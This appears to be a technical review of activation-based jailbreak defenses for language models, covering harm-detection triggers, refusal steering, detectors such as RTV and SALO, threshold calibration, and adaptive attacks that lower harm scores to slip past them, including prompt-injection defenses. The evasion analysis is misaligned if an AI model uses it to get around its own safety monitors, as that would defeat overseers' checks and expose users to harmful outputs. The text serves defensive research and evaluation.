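| Disguise | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| A persona for the model to adopt | High | Low |
| Automated rewriting | Low | High |
| Request hidden in a coding task | Low | Low |

A trigger based on harmfulness should catch the persona jailbreak and miss the others. The coding disguise is a coupled failure, because its activations are close to those of harmless prompts on both measures. The rewriting result is stranger, because the model answered despite a high refusal signal. The refusal signal at one layer evidently doesn't determine what the model will do, which is another reason not to take the linear case too literally.

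The same study also tested CAST, and the results fit this picture. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST reduced the success rate of the rewriting attack from 47.0% to 37.3%, but the coding attack's rate only fell from 35.0% to 34.3%. Chua and colleagues don't report how often the trigger fired, so the steering may have failed rather than the trigger. They were also promoting their own method, and CAST's condition vector isn't the same as their harmfulness direction.

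### Coupling the signals on purpose

The HARC method trains the model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions. It addresses a different problem from a trigger, which seems to need the opposite. In an ordinary model, a jailbreak can succeed by suppressing refusal while the harmfulness signal remains high. If harmfulness reliably activates refusal too, the attacker has to suppress both.

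The average success rate of four published attack methods fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B, with no increase in over-refusal on XSTest. The coding disguise still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. The training strengthens an existing signal, and the disguised inputs produced almost none.

Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against adaptive attacks or combine it with a trigger. A trigger would probably add less to a model trained with HARC than to an ordinary one, because a harmfulness trigger mainly helps by catching requests that the model represents as harmful but doesn't refuse, and HARC has already trained the model to refuse many of those.

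### Sharing a layer

CAST checks its trigger at layer 7 in Hermes 2 Pro and steers from layer 15 upward, whereas JBShield does both at the same layers. Sharing layers doesn't in itself make evasion easier, because when an on/off trigger stays off, no steering is applied at any layer. The trigger and steering also aren't independent just because they use different layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a signal that is weak at layer 7 may well remain weak at layer 15.

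The harmfulness and refusal directions align more closely in some layers than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two directions peaks around layer 12 and falls in layers 20 to 28. A trigger that reads a late layer might therefore measure harmfulness more independently of refusal.

Ball and colleagues found that steering Qwen 1.5 14B worked well in the middle layers and much less well in early and late ones. If the trigger uses a late layer, the middle layers have already processed the prompt by the time the score is available. The defense must then either wait until the reply to steer them or run the prompt through the model again.

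### Directions that detect harm but steer badly

A direction can be useful for detection without being useful for steering, so researchers have to test each use separately. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests a single harmfulness direction both ways. It uses the direction's score to check whether harmfulness is detectable in the activations, and it adds or removes the direction to check whether this affects refusal.

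Kwon found that a direction can restore some refusal selectively, but much less well than it detects harm. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Adding it to the activations during a jailbreak restored refusal of up to 83% of harmful requests, but the model then also refused 40% of harmless ones. The results also depended on where the direction was added. In a separate comparison at one fixed strength, the model refused 58% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones when the direction was added at every token, and 48% and 12% when it was added only during the reply.

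Choosing another refusal vector may not improve the trade-off, because the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues tested differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing context. Selectivity in gated steering therefore has to come mostly from the trigger.

### A push that grows as refusal weakens

A trigger and steering can share a direction without failing together. AdaSteer pushes harder toward refusal as an input's refusal signal falls. Suppose the refusal vector has length 1 and the steering strength rises by 0.5 for every unit the signal falls. An input that lowers the signal by 4 then gets an extra push of 2, leaving a net fall of 2. For a net fall of 4, the attacker would have to lower the signal by 8. If the strength rose by 1 for every unit, the extra push would cancel any fall.

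AlphaSteer steers less as its harm score falls, so an attacker who lowers the measured signal weakens AlphaSteer's steering but strengthens AdaSteer's. How steering strength responds to the signal can therefore matter more than whether the trigger and steering directions match. Ball and colleagues mention related work by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, who adjust steering strength to how much of a feature an activation already contains, with less distortion of harmless inputs.

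However, AdaSteer's second measurement cancels the push for inputs that look harmless, so an attacker can target that measurement instead. The persuasion jailbreaks that got past Latent Guard suggest that some disguises may already have this effect, though they weren't designed to.

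## Does lowering the score also spoil the request?

Changing an input to lower its harm score can also garble the request, so that the model answers a different, harmless question. The attacker then evades the trigger but doesn't get an answer to the original request.

The re-evaluation of JBShield probably includes many such cases. In the combined attack, Derya and Sunar stopped each search once an input evaded the trigger and the model didn't refuse. Only 47 of the 88 inputs they found got harmful answers. The other 41 replies were presumably neither refusals nor harmful. Evasion may not have caused all of these failures, because attacks that ignore the trigger also produce some useless answers.

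A prompt can also score low and keep the request intact. This was true of the persuasion jailbreaks that got past Latent Guard, the detector by Zhao and colleagues, and of automated rewriting in the tests by Chua and colleagues. Once the model began replying to a successful prompt of this kind, its activations resembled those of ordinary harmful replies, even though the prompt had looked harmless.

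Lowering the score prevents a harmful answer only if the score measures something the attack needs. When attackers lowered only one of JBShield's two scores, they evaded the trigger on all 100 requests but got no harmful answers. When they lowered only the other score, they got 47 harmful answers. The developers of two newer detectors, RTV and SALO, claim that their scores measure something the attack needs.

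### A profile of 15 numbers

Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the replacement detector by Derya and Sunar, measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction. It does this for the last five tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32 (the final layer) of Llama 3 8B, which gives a profile of 15 numbers.

The code compares this profile with those of 100 harmless and 100 ordinary harmful prompts. A jailbreak should match neither group. The inputs that had evaded JBShield lay between the two groups at layer 18 but had moved toward the harmful group by layer 32. Harmless and ordinary harmful prompts were more consistent from layer to layer.

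RTV measures how far a profile is from a group by the Mahalanobis distance:

d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

f is the new profile and μ is the group's average profile. Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each number varies within the group and which numbers vary together. Σ⁻¹ divides by this variation, so a difference from the average counts for more if it is unusual for the group.

With only two numbers, the formula is simpler. Let x and y be their distances from the group's averages, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

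d = √((x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²))

Suppose ρ is 0.8, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together. A profile at (2, 2) has a distance of √(1.6 / 0.36), or about 2.1. A profile at (2, −2) has a distance of √(14.4 / 0.36), or about 6.3. Both are two standard deviations from average on each number, so their straight-line distance from the center is the same. The second is much more suspicious because its numbers have moved in opposite directions. An input that looks harmless at one layer and harmful at another stands out in the same way.

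RTV's score is the smaller of the distances to the two groups, and RTV flags an input if this score exceeds about 4.7. The median score was 2.7 for harmless prompts, 2.7 for ordinary harmful prompts and 7.1 for inputs that had evaded JBShield.

RTV doesn't flag a prompt that resembles either group. It therefore flags almost no plain harmful requests and leaves them to the model's own refusal. Like Latent Guard, RTV is only a detector, but a defender could use it as a trigger for steering.

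### What RTV catches when nobody is aiming at it

With its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, RTV detected all 164 inputs that Derya and Sunar had made to evade JBShield. At a 1% rate, it detected 133 (81%). They describe the 164 as all the inputs from their attack runs, but their results for those runs list 463, and they don't explain the difference.

Their false-positive rate also counts alarms on ordinary harmful prompts. On harmless prompts alone, the 5% setting gave 7 false alarms in 100. Those prompts were everyday instructions, so the result doesn't show how RTV treats harmless questions that sound alarming.

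The attackers behind these 164 inputs weren't trying to evade RTV. Layer 18's five numbers alone were enough to detect 160 of them, nearly as many as the full profile caught. This test can't show what the other ten numbers contribute against an attacker who knows about them.

Derya and Sunar also tried 50 jailbreaks from each of nine published methods. RTV detected every jailbreak from five of the methods and 96% from a sixth. The table shows the percentage detected for the other three.

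| Method | Disguise | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Nonsense text after the request | 88 | 98 |
| AutoDAN | Readable prompt that a program evolves automatically | 72 | 97 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another language model | 58 | 77 |

JBShield had an advantage because its calibration includes jailbreaks from the method it has to detect, while RTV's includes none. The comparison is also rough because JBShield's figures probably come from a different test, since 77% of 50 prompts would be 38.5, which is not a whole number.

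RTV missed 21 of the 50 PAIR jailbreaks, although nobody had designed them to evade it. Derya and Sunar think fluent rewriting produces a profile close to that of the harmless group. Measurements by Chua and colleagues suggest another possibility, because PAIR is the rewriting method whose successful prompts kept a high refusal signal. RTV measures only the refusal direction, so such prompts could look like ordinary harmful ones, which it also lets through. Derya and Sunar don't report which group the missed prompts resembled or how many got harmful answers.

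### Do refusal and evasion pull in opposite directions?

RTV did far better than JBShield against attackers who knew everything about it, including the profile, the two groups and the threshold. Derya and Sunar tried two adaptive attacks on 100 requests each. The attacks got a harmful answer without setting off the alarm on 4% and 7% of requests. The average search took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

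They explain this by a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The attacker has to push the activation at layer 18 away from the refusal direction to get an answer, but they say an input needs a positive cosine with that same direction to look harmless. They attribute the 7% to requests already so close to the harmless group that the conflict was weak.

But the two aims don't conflict if the refusal direction is what Derya and Sunar define it to be, the harmful average minus the harmless average:

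r = m_harmful − m_harmless

m_harmful · r − m_harmless · r = r · r, which is always positive

So harmful prompts must on average lie further along r than harmless ones. Moving away from refusal therefore means moving toward the harmless group, which the attacker also needs to do to evade RTV.

The mistake seems to be a sign error. Derya and Sunar report positive cosines for harmless prompts and negative cosines for harmful ones, the reverse of what their definition implies. The direction they measured along must therefore point from harmful to harmless. A positive cosine then means little refusal, so an attacker who suppresses refusal makes the cosine more positive, as the harmless profile requires.

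*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports an earlier experiment that also counts against the conflict. The researchers appended a nonsense suffix, known to get answers from the model, to 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat had refused. The similarity to the refusal direction fell to a level that "closely resembles that of harmless instructions", but it stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. The experiment covered only one suffix, one model and the last token, but there the jailbreak made the requests look harmless without any extra effort.

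The attacks on RTV show the same association. In 200 attempts, every input that evaded the detector had also stopped the model from refusing. If the two aims conflicted, some inputs should have evaded RTV but still been refused. This resembles the linear case where trigger and refusal share a direction, so lowering the refusal signal also helps with evasion.

### Why did so few attacks on RTV succeed?

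Evasion was clearly the hard part, since the attackers stopped the model from refusing about 95% of the requests. To evade RTV, an input's 15 numbers must all fit the harmless group's pattern, not just move toward it. The inputs made for JBShield were only partway there at layer 18 and drifted back toward the harmful group in later layers. Matching so many related numbers at once may be difficult even if nothing conflicts with it. In that case a better search might succeed more often, whereas a true conflict would limit any search.

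The attack may also have been faulty. Derya and Sunar write that it moves profiles toward the harmless group, but the formula they print would move them away from it. This may be only a misprint, which would not affect the results. But if the experiments used the printed formula, part of the attack pushed profiles in the wrong direction, and the low success rates are little evidence of how well RTV resists attack. Nobody outside the team can check yet, because they plan to release the code only after peer review.

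Derya and Sunar also support their account of the 7% by noting that the successful searches ended early. The 7 successes in the stronger attack took about 30% of the allowed time, and the 4 in the weaker attack took about 12%. They conclude that some requests are easy and the rest are nearly impossible. That could be right, but it relies on few successes. They could test it by checking whether those requests were closer to the harmless group before the attack, but they don't report doing so.

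The search times also suggest that some inputs evaded RTV but no longer conveyed the request. Searches in the stronger attack used 86% of the allowed time on average. The 7 successes alone would have lowered that average only to 95%, so at least 10 other searches must have ended early without a harmful answer. If the stopping rule was the same as in the attack on JBShield, those inputs got past RTV and received a reply that was neither a refusal nor harmful.

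This would be a different conflict from the one Derya and Sunar describe. Suppressing refusal would still help an input look harmless, but making it look harmless at every layer might leave the model unable to identify what the user wanted. In that case, attackers would also have evaded RTV more often than the 7% suggests. The published results don't include the replies, so this is a guess.

A detector isn't safe just because it measures distance. In other work, attackers have evaded distance-based detectors on raw activations. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that detection on an image classifier fell from 100% to 0% with almost no loss of attack success.

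### SALO and the lost request

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, claim more directly that evasion destroys the request. They first looked for where refusal forms by writing pairs of prompts that differed only in the harmful part, copying activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, and checking whether the model now refused.

Across 40 pairs, copying activations worked best at the tokens just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. The effect weakened at later tokens and partly returned at the last one. In a larger comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, copying a single token's activations caused refusal in over 60% of cases at the best layers just after the harmful word, and in about 30% at the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the refusal trajectory.

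Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. An attack that appends text after the request can therefore change the activations at the end of the prompt, where many detectors measure them, but not the activations at the request's own tokens.

SALO, their detector, is a small neural network that scans the raw activations of about ten middle layers at every token. Each of its filters looks for a local pattern, and SALO keeps only each filter's strongest response in the prompt. Averaging over the prompt instead reduced detection of AutoDAN on Llama 3.1 8B from 100% to zero, presumably because the signal occupies only a few tokens.

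Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks. They set its threshold for a 10% false-positive rate on XSTest. It detected 85% to 100% of jailbreaks in each of nine tests covering three attack methods and three models.

The adaptive test used 70 harmful requests on Qwen 2.5 7B. The attacker had full access to the model and to SALO, and prioritized evasion over getting an answer. Detection fell from 98.6% under the ordinary attack to 84.3% under the adaptive one, and harmful answers fell from 25.7% to 7.0%. The share of inputs that both evaded SALO and got a harmful answer was 1.4% under both attacks.

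Hu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal SALO reads without also erasing the request's harmful meaning. They call this loss of meaning semantic collapse. In one example, a request about manipulating financial markets evaded SALO, but the model gave a confused reply about a programming tool.

### Is it the detector or a weak attack?

The percentages can be turned back into counts of inputs, which show more than the totals do.

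| Outcome | Ordinary attack | Attacker aimed at SALO |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, harmful answer | 17 | 4 |
| Detected, no harmful answer | 52 | 55 |
| Not detected, harmful answer | 1 | 1 |
| Not detected, no harmful answer | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 70 |

Only 1 of the 11 inputs that evaded SALO (9%) got a harmful answer, which fits semantic collapse. But the rate was about as low for the inputs that SALO detected. Of those, 4 of 59 (7%) got a harmful answer, compared with 17 of 69 (25%) in the ordinary attack.

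If a low score destroyed the request, the inputs that kept a high score should have done better than the others, but they didn't. Their scores may also have fallen without crossing the threshold, and Hu and colleagues don't report scores for the whole set. But a simpler explanation is that the attacker put so much effort into evasion that every input suffered, whether or not it evaded SALO.

Semantic collapse also fits poorly with the reasoning behind SALO. The attacker only added text after the request, and such text can't change the activations at the request's own tokens, so most of the signal SALO looks for should have remained. The added text must have lowered the score in some other way, probably by introducing something that SALO's filters count as a sign of a harmless prompt. It separately drew the model's attention away from the request. One suffix did both in the printed example,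 but this doesn't show that lowering the score requires drawing attention away from the request.

Several details suggest that the attack was weak. The search was about a tenth as long as the average search against RTV, though on a different model. Even the ordinary version got harmful answers to only about a quarter of requests. Its inputs also seem to have been easy to detect. In the main test on the same model, SALO missed nearly 12% of inputs from the same attack method, but here it missed only 1 of 70. If the true miss rate were 12%, so few misses would happen by chance less than once in 500 tests.

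Hu and colleagues also tried only one balance between the attacker's two aims, and it strongly favored evasion. SALO caught nearly everything when evasion had no weight, while the heavy weight they tried spoiled the requests. An attacker would look for a balance between these extremes. Testing the range between them could show whether any balance gives both a low score and a harmful answer. If none did, even with long searches, that would be good evidence that the two aims conflict.

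The sample is also small. One success in 70 is compatible with a true rate of almost 8%, so it doesn't show that SALO is harder to beat than RTV. The success that Hu and colleagues print, a request for a review of a product the writer had never used, wasn't clearly harmful either. They argue that SALO was right to score it low because the model itself shows little resistance to such requests.

A low score and a spoiled request do go together in one case, when someone writes the request in a code that the model can't read. The model then has no harmful meaning to represent. Hu and colleagues warn that SALO may not fire on such inputs, but the model can't carry out the request either. The more dangerous requests are those that the model understands well enough to answer but doesn't represent as harmful. The persuasion and rewriting jailbreaks show that such requests exist, and both use fluent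 language, which neither adaptive test covered.

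## Can a threshold be set that holds against an adaptive attacker?

Persuasion and rewriting jailbreaks can lower a prompt's harm score and still elicit a harmful answer. A defender could lower the threshold so that the trigger fires on those inputs again. However, the trigger would then also fire on any harmless prompts that score in the same range, and the attacker might still evade it by lowering the score further.

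### Searching for the best F1 score

CAST sets its threshold by trying many values and keeping the one that sorts the training prompts best. Its measure of success is the F1 score, calculated from precision and recall:

precision = harmful prompts caught / all prompts on which the trigger fires

recall = harmful prompts caught / all harmful prompts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

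Suppose a trigger catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and also fires on 30 of 100 harmless ones. Its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, its recall is 0.9, and its F1 is 0.82. With the same prompts, a trigger that fires on everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The F1 of 0.73 that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues got from CAST's search on Gemma 2 2B is only a little better than that, if their two sets were the same size.

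Lee and colleagues first record how similar every training prompt is to the condition vector at each layer in the first half of the model. The code then computes the F1 score for each combination of layer, threshold and comparison direction (fire above the threshold or below it) and keeps the best. It can also combine layers, so that the trigger fires if any of them meets the condition. With 16 layers, 100 thresholds and two directions, the search covers 3,200 rules before it combines any layers.

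The best score among thousands of triggers is partly luck. If 1,000 triggers guessed at random on 40 prompts, half of them harmful, a typical one would get 20 right, but the luckiest would get about 30, an apparent accuracy of 75%. On new prompts, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

Luck matters much less for CAST's main trigger because that search used 8,100 prompts, and the best of 1,000 random triggers would classify only about 52% of them correctly. Neighboring thresholds also sort most prompts the same way, so the search tests fewer distinct rules than the number of candidates suggests.

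The choice of prompts inflates the result more than luck does. Testing on held-out prompts removes the luck, but the training and test prompts came from the same two collections, so a trigger can still score well by telling those collections apart.

F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, a trigger that catches 90% with 5% false positives has an F1 of 0.92. With a million harmless prompts instead, the same trigger still catches 900 harmful ones but misfires 50,000 times, and its F1 falls to 0.03. A defender can therefore learn little from a high F1 on balanced data about how often the trigger will misfire on ordinary users.

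### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

A defender can also choose the false-positive rate and let that determine the threshold. To allow 5%, the defender runs the trigger on 1,000 harmless prompts, sorts their scores, and puts the threshold just below the 50th highest. This threshold is the 95% quantile of the harmless scores. The 1% and 5% settings for RTV were also target false-positive rates.

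This method needs no examples of attacks, so the threshold doesn't depend on which jailbreaks the defender collected. It also makes the downside explicit. But the defender has to measure separately how many harmful requests the trigger will catch.

The rate is also only an estimate. With 100 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the true rate could easily be from about 2% to 10%. A 1% target on the same 100 prompts is even less reliable, since the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores.

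If a service receives a million harmless prompts a day, a 5% false-positive rate means 50,000 false alarms. The steered Falcon-Mamba model refused 94% of the harmless prompts that set off the trigger, and at that rate 50,000 false alarms would lead to 47,000 refusals. If the same traffic includes 1,000 harmful prompts and the trigger catches 990 of them, only about one alarm in 50 is correct.

On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST's trigger raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.0% to 2.4%, or 7 more refusals among 500 test prompts. At that rate, there would be 14,000 more refusals in a million harmless prompts. For Zephyr, the increase of 6.6 percentage points would mean 66,000 more. Both rates were measured on everyday instructions, so a service whose users ask more sensitive questions could see larger increases.

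### What happens when the scores move

A simple model shows why moving the threshold can't always make up for an attack. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a center of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful scores have the same shape but center on 4. For a threshold θ and a distribution centered on μ, the share of scores above the threshold is

share above θ = Φ(μ − θ)

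where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false positives and catches 99% of harmful requests.

Suppose an attacker rewords the requests so that their scores center on 1 instead of 4. The table shows how each threshold performs before and after the change.

| Threshold | False positives | Original harmful requests caught | Adapted harmful requests caught |
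|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 99.1% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | over 99.9% | 84.1% |
| −1.33 | 90.8% | over 99.9% | 99.0% |

At the original threshold, detection falls from 99% to 26%. To get back to 99%, the defender has to lower the threshold so far that the trigger fires on about 91% of harmless prompts. The defense then steers nearly every input, which the trigger was supposed to avoid.

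Choosing the threshold with the best F1 would have worked slightly worse. With equal numbers of original harmful and harmless prompts, that threshold would be near 2, halfway between the two centers, and would catch only 16% of the adapted requests. If the defender repeated the search with the adapted requests, the best F1 would be about 0.72, at a threshold that fires on 54% of harmless prompts.

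Choosing a threshold only means choosing a row of the table. The error rates in those rows depend on the distance between the two centers, which has to be about 4 to catch 99% of harmful requests with 5% false positives. A lasting defense therefore needs a score that attackers can't move far without losing the answer they want.

The model leaves out the attacker's response to a new threshold, so its adapted scores stay centered on 1 wherever the defender sets it. An attacker who knows the new threshold can keep rewording the input until the score falls below it. If that happens, the table overstates how well low thresholds work. The table could also understate how well they work, because each further change to the input takes more effort and may spoil the request. Finding out which effect is larger requires running a new attack against the new threshold.

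### Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks

A quantile threshold keeps its intended false-positive rate only on prompts like those used to set it. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this by placing harmless but alarming-sounding questions inside jailbreak templates. A user might send a similar prompt by asking an innocent question during a roleplay. On Falcon-Mamba, a probe trained only on plain prompts fired on 78% of the templated questions.

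The researchers then added such prompts to the probe's training data, labeled as harmless. The false positives disappeared, and the probe still caught every harmful request in a template. They repeated the test on other models. For Zamba2, which mixes attention and Mamba layers, they tried the probe on the output of each kind of layer.

| Model | False positives on harmless prompts in templates: plain training | After adding such prompts to training |
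|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

Attack success rate, the usual measure of a defense, wouldn't have revealed this problem. On Mistral it was 15% with the plain probe and 14% with the improved one, because both fired on every harmful prompt in a template. Over-refusal on plain harmless prompts looked fine too.

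The effect on ordinary users depends on how many of them use templates in their prompts. Suppose a defender sets the threshold for 1% false positives on plain prompts, and 1% of a million harmless prompts use a template. A probe that fires on 78% of the template prompts adds 7,800 false alarms to the 9,900 from plain prompts, so the overall false positive rate is nearly 1.8%.

Retraining the probe doesn't always work. On Zamba2's Mamba output, a template changes the activations in much the same way as harmful content does. A linear probe can't separate the two even when trained on examples of both, so no threshold would help either.

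Good results on one template don't guarantee good results on another. In this test, RWKV-6's probe fired on every harmful prompt in a template and on no harmless one. Yet the same model's trigger never fired on harmful requests inside the roleplay template described earlier, presumably because the two tests used different templates.

Harmful prompts can also go undetected without any disguise if their category of harm was missing from the training data. Bosco and Srinivasan kept one category out of the training data and set the threshold for 5% false alarms. A direction computed from a few labeled prompts on Falcon-Mamba caught 62.8% of harmful prompts in the missing category, and one transferred from Llama, where labels were plentiful, caught 74.2%. Both rates are far below the near-perfect detection that probes reach on familiar categories.

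### Bland wording and CounterSteer

A defense can also overlook an input for reasons other than missing examples. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defense against prompt injection that has no trigger. It subtracts a fixed vector from the activations of all text that an agent's tools return, such as emails and web pages. The vector comes from comparing cases where the model followed a hidden instruction with cases where it resisted.

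Without a trigger, the defense has no threshold for an attacker to get below. But Russinovich points out that the fixed strength still sets a sensitivity. An instruction that relies only weakly on the measured direction can keep working after the subtraction.

In one test, the attacker could see only the agent's outputs and had to find an input that made the agent put a value chosen by the attacker into an otherwise legitimate action. The defense reduced the success rate of individual attempts from 71% to 30%, but that was not enough against an attacker who could keep trying. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 without the defense.

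The most effective attack wordings were bland corrections, while the fitted direction mainly captured instructions that claim authority. In related measurements, the defense cut the success of authority-styled attacks by 65% to 79%, but cut the success of plainly worded attacks by only 34%.

Adding more examples of bland wording may not repair the defense, for two reasons. First, most of the attacker's wordings came from the same range of variations that Russinovich had used to fit the direction, so they weren't entirely new to the defense. Second, when he trained probes on the hidden instructions to predict which ones the model would follow, they did little better than guessing. Their AUC, the chance that a followed instruction scores higher than an ignored one, was 0.527, where 0.5 is chance.

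Russinovich concludes that this weakness is a limit of the method, not a fitting error. The evidence supports this conclusion for linear probes on the injected text, though a different kind of probe might find a signal. More calibration data therefore helps in setting a threshold only if the score distinguishes the new examples from harmless text.

### When does recalibration help?

Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of prompts didn't stop an attacker who knew the new settings. Bosco and Srinivasan got a better result with their probe on Falcon-Mamba, after an attack that directly targeted the probe's score.

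The attacker had full access to the probe and searched for text that would lower its scores on many harmful requests. The probe fired on every request until this text was added, and then it fired on none. Attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%.

The attack succeeded partly because of the default threshold. The probe fired when its estimated probability of harm exceeded 50%, which corresponds to a raw score above 0. The attack lowered the median score of harmful prompts from 7.8 to −7.7, but harmless prompts averaged about −24. A quantile threshold with 1% false positives was therefore near −18, and at that setting the probe again fired on all the attacked prompts.

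The same logic applies here as in the bell-curve example, though the two cases look like opposites. Here, the attack had moved the harmful scores below the threshold but not close to the harmless ones, so the defender could lower the threshold without flagging many more harmless prompts. In the bell-curve example, the two groups overlapped after the attack.

The 1% figure may understate the drawback of lowering the threshold to −18. At the default threshold of 0, the trigger fired on 21% of the difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard. With the same probe, a threshold of −18 fires on all of those and probably on many more. The attacker also searched for text that worked across many requests, and a separate search for each request might lower the scores further.

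Bosco and Srinivasan then changed how the score is calculated. The original probe averages over the prompt's tokens, so harmless text can hide a harmful passage. The new version gives more weight to tokens that look harmful. An attack aimed at this version barely changed the median score, which stayed at about 46, above the threshold of 6, and the probe fired on every prompt.

That is better evidence than the recalibration alone, because the attacker targeted the repaired probe and made no progress. But the attacker could only add text to the request. Someone who rewrites the harmful passage itself could still lower its score, as persuasion and rewriting jailbreaks do.

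### A threshold for each kind of harm

CAST can use a separate condition vector and threshold for each kind of harm. In Lee and colleagues' settings for Llama 3.1 8B, the hate speech trigger fires above 0.013 at layer 7 and the crime trigger fires below 0.03 at layer 3, so a single threshold for both would make little sense.

Several triggers together produce more false positives than one. If steering starts whenever any of five triggers fires, and each has a 2% false-positive rate, the combined rate is about 9.6% if their false positives are independent. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each trigger's rate would have to be about 1%, so each would catch fewer harmful requests.

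The re-tests by Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that such tuning is difficult. Gemma 2 9B with CAST refused 19% of harmless prompts with the crime trigger and 36% with the legal advice trigger. A combined defense would refuse at least 36%. Llama 3.2 3B with the sexual content trigger refused only 9.8% of the prompts it was meant to refuse.

Separate thresholds could still help where one harmfulness direction fits some categories badly. Firing on any high score also avoids JBShield's weakness, where one low score keeps the trigger off. But a request about crime may set off only the crime trigger, leaving the attacker just one score to lower. These tests used ordinary harmful requests, so they don't show whether separate thresholds make an adaptive attack harder.

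### Would hiding or varying the threshold help?

An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how far to lower the score, though the defense's refusals give some of this away.

CounterSteer has no threshold, but it offers some evidence about secrecy. Russinovich had an attacker rebuild the defense's direction from the published recipe and the public model. The copy had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original, so keeping the vector secret would have hidden very little. Attacks built with the copy succeeded in none of 12 cases. When Russinovich gave the attacker the exact vector and strength, attacks succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

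Keeping the vector and its strength secret wouldn't have stopped the most successful attack, a search that used only the agent's outputs and succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. The search had an easier goal than the other attacks, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with theirs. On the harder goal of making the agent take an entirely different action, it succeeded in 3 of 18 cases.

In the bell-curve example, choosing the threshold at random for each request catches fewer adapted requests than a fixed threshold with the same false-positive rate. If the defense chooses between thresholds of 1 and 2 with equal probability, it catches 33% of the adapted requests with 9% false positives. A fixed threshold of 1.34 also gives 9% false positives but catches 37%. Random switching does worse here because the lower threshold adds more false positives than its extra detections justify.

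Random switching also helps attackers who retry. An input that scores 1.5 gets past the trigger half the time, so it would have a seven in eight chance of getting past at least once in three tries. A defense could avoid this by keeping one random threshold for each user, which would still leave attackers unsure how far to lower the score. No paper in this literature tests either version.

Graded strength has a similar gap in its evidence, because researchers haven't tested it separately from the other differences between methods.

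Of these options, changing the score has the best support because it withstood an attack designed to defeat it. Recalibration has the next best support, but only when harmful inputs still score well above harmless ones.

### How to report a threshold

A single attack success rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at which it was measured. In the bell-curve example, suppose the unsteered model answers 80% of the requests that the trigger misses, and steering stops every request that the trigger catches. With 5% false positives, attack success is 0.7% before the attacker adapts and 59% afterward. Publishing only the 0.7% figure would be accurate but would mislead readers about the defense.

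A less misleading report would plot adaptive attack success against over-refusal at different thresholds, with a new attack run against each one. Reusing inputs from an attack on one threshold would measure how the trigger classifies those inputs at other thresholds, not how well it resists an attacker who knows the threshold in use.

Lee and colleagues could have drawn part of such a curve. They describe the threshold as a way to make the defense stricter or more permissive, but they report only one setting per model. Their results therefore can't show what drawbacks a higher detection rate would have had.

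The over-refusal axis should be based on the model's replies as well as the trigger's false-positive rate, since the two can differ. It should also be reported separately for several kinds of harmless prompt, because an average over everyday instructions, alarming-sounding questions and harmless prompts in templates could hide a failure on one of them. For example, one probe fired on 78% of the harmless prompts in templates.

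Defenders should choose thresholds on one set of prompts and report results on another. Kasliwal and colleagues set the strength of their method so that the model would refuse fewer than 10% of harmless prompts, or 15% for health and legal advice. In their main results for sexual content, however, Llama 3.2 3B refused 12.8% of harmless prompts, perhaps because they applied the limit to different prompts from those in the final test. Defenders should report the measured rate rather than the target.

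Comparisons between defenses should also hold one of the two rates fixed. Kasliwal and colleagues say they tuned every method to refuse a similar share of harmful prompts and then compared over-refusal. The design is sensible, but the published figures don't match it closely. In the same test on Llama 3.2 3B, CAST refused 9.8% of harmful prompts and 0.6% of harmless ones, while their method refused 50.4% and 12.8%, so neither method was better on both rates.

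The attack success axis should count every request the attacker tried, including those for which the search found no input. The success rate also needs a margin of error, since zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The graph should also show results against the undefended model, so readers can see whether the attack was strong enough to test the defense.

Russinovich's comparison of prompt injection defenses uses a format close to this one, reporting attack success alongside the share of harmless tasks the agent still completes. The figures below are for the model gpt-oss-20b and attacks that don't adapt. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are separate classifiers that filter suspicious text.

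| Defense | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
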